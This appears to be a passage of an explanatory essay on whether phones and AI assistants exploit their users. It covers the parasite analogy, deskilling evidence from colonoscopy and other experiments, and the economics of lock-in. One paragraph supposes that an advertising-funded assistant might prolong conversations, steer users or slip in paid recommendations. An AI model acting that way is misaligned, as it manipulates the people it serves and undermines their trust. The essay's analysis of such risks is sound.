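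But hosts give things up in mutualisms too, and Brown and Brooks's list of harms doesn't show that phones do more harm than good. They acknowledge large benefits, such as help with managing diabetes. Their evidence that apps increasingly serve companies suggests that phones could serve their users better, but people may still be better off with these phones than with none, just as the Michigan rhizobia may still help clover. Their conclusion is also more cautious than the word "parasite" suggests. In *Smartphones*, ANU's announcement of the paper, they compare users and phones to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time".

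In Brown and Brooks's account, phones became more exploitative as people came to need them more, unlike fungi in rich soil, which become more exploitative as plants need them less. Phones became harder to give up because banks and governments moved services onto apps and people began relying on phones for tasks such as remembering facts.

Brown and Brooks compare this with cleaner wrasse, small fish that eat parasites off larger fish. A wrasse sometimes bites the larger fish, which can then chase it away or stop visiting. This kind of policing requires a partner that can detect cheating and respond to it. Phone users often can't do either, since companies don't advertise how they hold people's attention. Brown and Brooks therefore favour collective measures, such as Australia's under-age social media ban and limits on addictive features and the sale of personal data.

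### Phones as part of the mind

Many philosophers instead regard a phone as an extension of its user's mind, as a notebook can be. Andy Clark, a leading defender of this idea, applies it to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that it is people's "basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". On this view, someone who can't remember phone numbers without a phone hasn't necessarily lost anything, because the memory has moved to the phone. The person and the phone together may remember more than the person did before.

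This is a good reply to the claim that relying on a device is itself a harm, but it doesn't answer the claim about whose interests the device serves, since a notebook, unlike a phone, has no advertisers. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* argues that outside control becomes a bigger ethical problem if phones are part of the mind, because people then pay rent for part of their own minds and see adverts in it. Brown and Brooks also leave room for a middle position. Downes (2025), in a note on their paper, quotes their description of phones as "symbiotic partners" that partly reflect companies' goals and can bring both benefits and harms.

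How far the argument applies to AI assistants depends partly on how they make money. If advertising pays for an assistant, its provider has the same reason as a social media company to prolong conversations and steer users. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee has less reason to do so, because every extra question adds to its computing bill, though it still wants users to renew. Exploitation could be harder to detect in an assistant than in a phone app, because a user who can notice an hour lost to scrolling may not realize that a product recommendation was paid for.

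In ANU Reporter's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, Brown says it is hard to know whether AI tools are "making us dumber" or freeing people to think about other things.

### A model of one person and one chatbot

Hu-Bolz and Stovold tried to express the comparison with parasites mathematically in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025). They start from a story about a person who can get answers from the world, which takes effort, or from a chatbot, which is easy but less reliable. The more the person asks the chatbot, the worse they become at finding things out for themselves, so they ask it more. The chatbot learns about the person and, through them, about the world.

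Their simulation is much simpler than the story. It has one person, one machine and one environment, each of which is always in one of two states. The person either knows the task well or doesn't, the machine is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. In each round, the person chooses a prompt, learning by trial and error which choices bring the most reward. The three states then change with probabilities that depend on one another. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the strength of each influence in advance, ran each version 50 times, and measured:

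- entropy, which is how unpredictable a state is
- mutual information, which is how much one party's state reveals about the other's
- transfer entropy, which is how much one party's past helps to predict what the other does next

In one version, the person's past strongly influenced the machine, but the machine's past hardly influenced the person. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call this parasitic behaviour. But this one-sided result follows largely from their settings, because they set the machine's direct influence on the person to 0.1, which by itself can change the person's chance of knowing the task by at most 2.5 percentage points. The machine also barely affects the person in this version, whereas the story is about someone who can't manage without it.

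One-sided information flow is also a poor test of harm. A barber learns what haircut a customer wants, and the customer learns nothing about cutting hair but leaves better off. An assistant that convinced its user of falsehoods would do harm while passing on plenty of information. Identifying a parasite would require comparing the person's results with and without the machine, and Hu-Bolz and Stovold report no such comparison. Nothing in their equations makes the person worse at using the environment as the person relies on the machine. They acknowledge they have not yet calibrated the model with real data, and they plan studies with real users.

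### Doctors who got used to AI

The best-known evidence that using AI can make people worse at working without it comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

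The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those done in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after it arrived, when doctors were still getting used to it.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
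| After AI arrived, switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

The measured effect of AI also depends on the baseline. Once the doctors were used to AI, they did 2.9 points better with it than without it, but even with it they did 3.1 points worse than before AI arrived. In the terms of de Mazancourt and colleagues, the first difference is like a proximate response, the second is like an ultimate response, and the 6-point fall in results without AI is like the acquired dependence. Neither the 2.9-point nor the 3.1-point difference is statistically significant, so AI may not have left the doctors worse off overall. But Budzyń and colleagues point out that trials comparing AI with no AI may overstate its benefit if the doctors in them have already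 become worse at working without it.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI, so something else could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did 74% more examinations in the second period. The new patients may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture, or busier doctors may have spent less time on each one. The study has no data on how long they spent looking.

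The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the 19 doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the total fall. The men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

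*Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction, treats the study as showing that AI harmed the doctors' abilities, and describes the examinations as randomly assigned. But the random assignment only separated AI days from non-AI days after the system arrived, so it cannot rule out other differences between the periods before and after its arrival.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the result contested. One of its objections is that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly, which it considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker for adenomas in general, since their number fell by about 20% and the drop narrowly missed significance (P = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas stayed the same, which is more reassuring for patients, though these were rare enough that the study could have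 missed a modest change.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost attention more than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. If so, they might recover within weeks of giving up AI.

### Skill loss in other work

Experiments from 2026 avoid some of these problems by assigning people to use AI or not, but they are short. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports one in which 168 people worked on reading comprehension problems, about half of them with AI. Everyone then did three problems without it. Those who had used AI solved 76% of these and skipped more than the others, who solved 89%. Since reading ability can't decline much in one session, the gap probably reflects less practice or less willingness to persist.

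Shen and Tamkin, researchers at Anthropic, ran a trial in which 52 software engineers did an unfamiliar coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz about the task, compared with 67% for the others. The AI group did especially badly on finding errors in code. These engineers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. That may be harder to put right, because someone who never learned to find errors has no earlier ability to recover.

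In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was cheaper, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed. Their later skill depended more on how much they still reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked. This is encouraging, because it suggests people can use AI without losing much skill if they keep reasoning. But people who are bad at puzzles may both reason less and ask for more help, so differences in their original ability may explain some of the results.

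Evidence from years of use is rarer. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had relied for more than a decade on automated software that didn't use AI. When the accountants lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* notes that evidence on earlier technologies mostly weighs against a general decline in skill. People probably lose particular skills they stop practising, but researchers don't yet know how much this happens with AI over years of ordinary work, or how quickly the skills return.

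### Being better off and being unable to leave

A service can still leave people better off overall after they lose the skill it replaces. A driver who can no longer read a map, for example, may still be better off with satellite navigation. The danger is that the driver will now accept much worse terms before giving up the navigation service.

Suppose an analyst writes 15 reports a week without AI and 20 with it. After a year of relying on it, she could write only 12 without it. If we measure the price of the service in reports, she is in this position:

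| Price | Reports left after paying | Compared with never having had AI (15) | Compared with giving it up now (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | +3 | +6 |
| 6 | 14 | −1 | +2 |
| 9 | 11 | −4 | −1 |

At a price of 6, or any other price between 5 and 8, the service has become a net cost, but she will keep paying because stopping would be worse. An observer who asked only whether she would miss the service would wrongly conclude that it was good for her.

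Whether the provider can charge that much depends on competition. Losing her skills makes the analyst need an AI service, but not necessarily this one. If a rival charges 2 and she would pay up to 1 more to avoid switching, her provider can charge only about 3, which still leaves her better off than before AI. Her position gets worse if switching becomes harder, for example because the assistant holds years of her records, or if the rivals disappear.

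She has little bargaining power of her own. If a provider has 100 million customers who each pay $20 a month, losing one of them costs it $20 of its $2 billion monthly revenue. One person's data is also a tiny part of what it can train on. So as a provider grows, it needs any one user less, even while that user is coming to need the service more. It still needs its users as a group, since losing a tenth of them would cost it $200 million a month. A large employer, a consumer organisation or a government can therefore bargain in a way that one user can't, which is a good reason to apply Brown and Brooks's case for collective action to AI.

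Skill loss weakens collective bargaining too. At a price of 6, analysts who had kept their skills would gain by boycotting the service together, because they would write 15 reports a week instead of keeping 14. Analysts who had lost their skills would write only 12, at least until they relearned how to work alone, and the provider could wait for them to come back. A legal limit on prices, or a rule that lets customers take their records to a rival, would help these analysts without requiring them to stop using AI.
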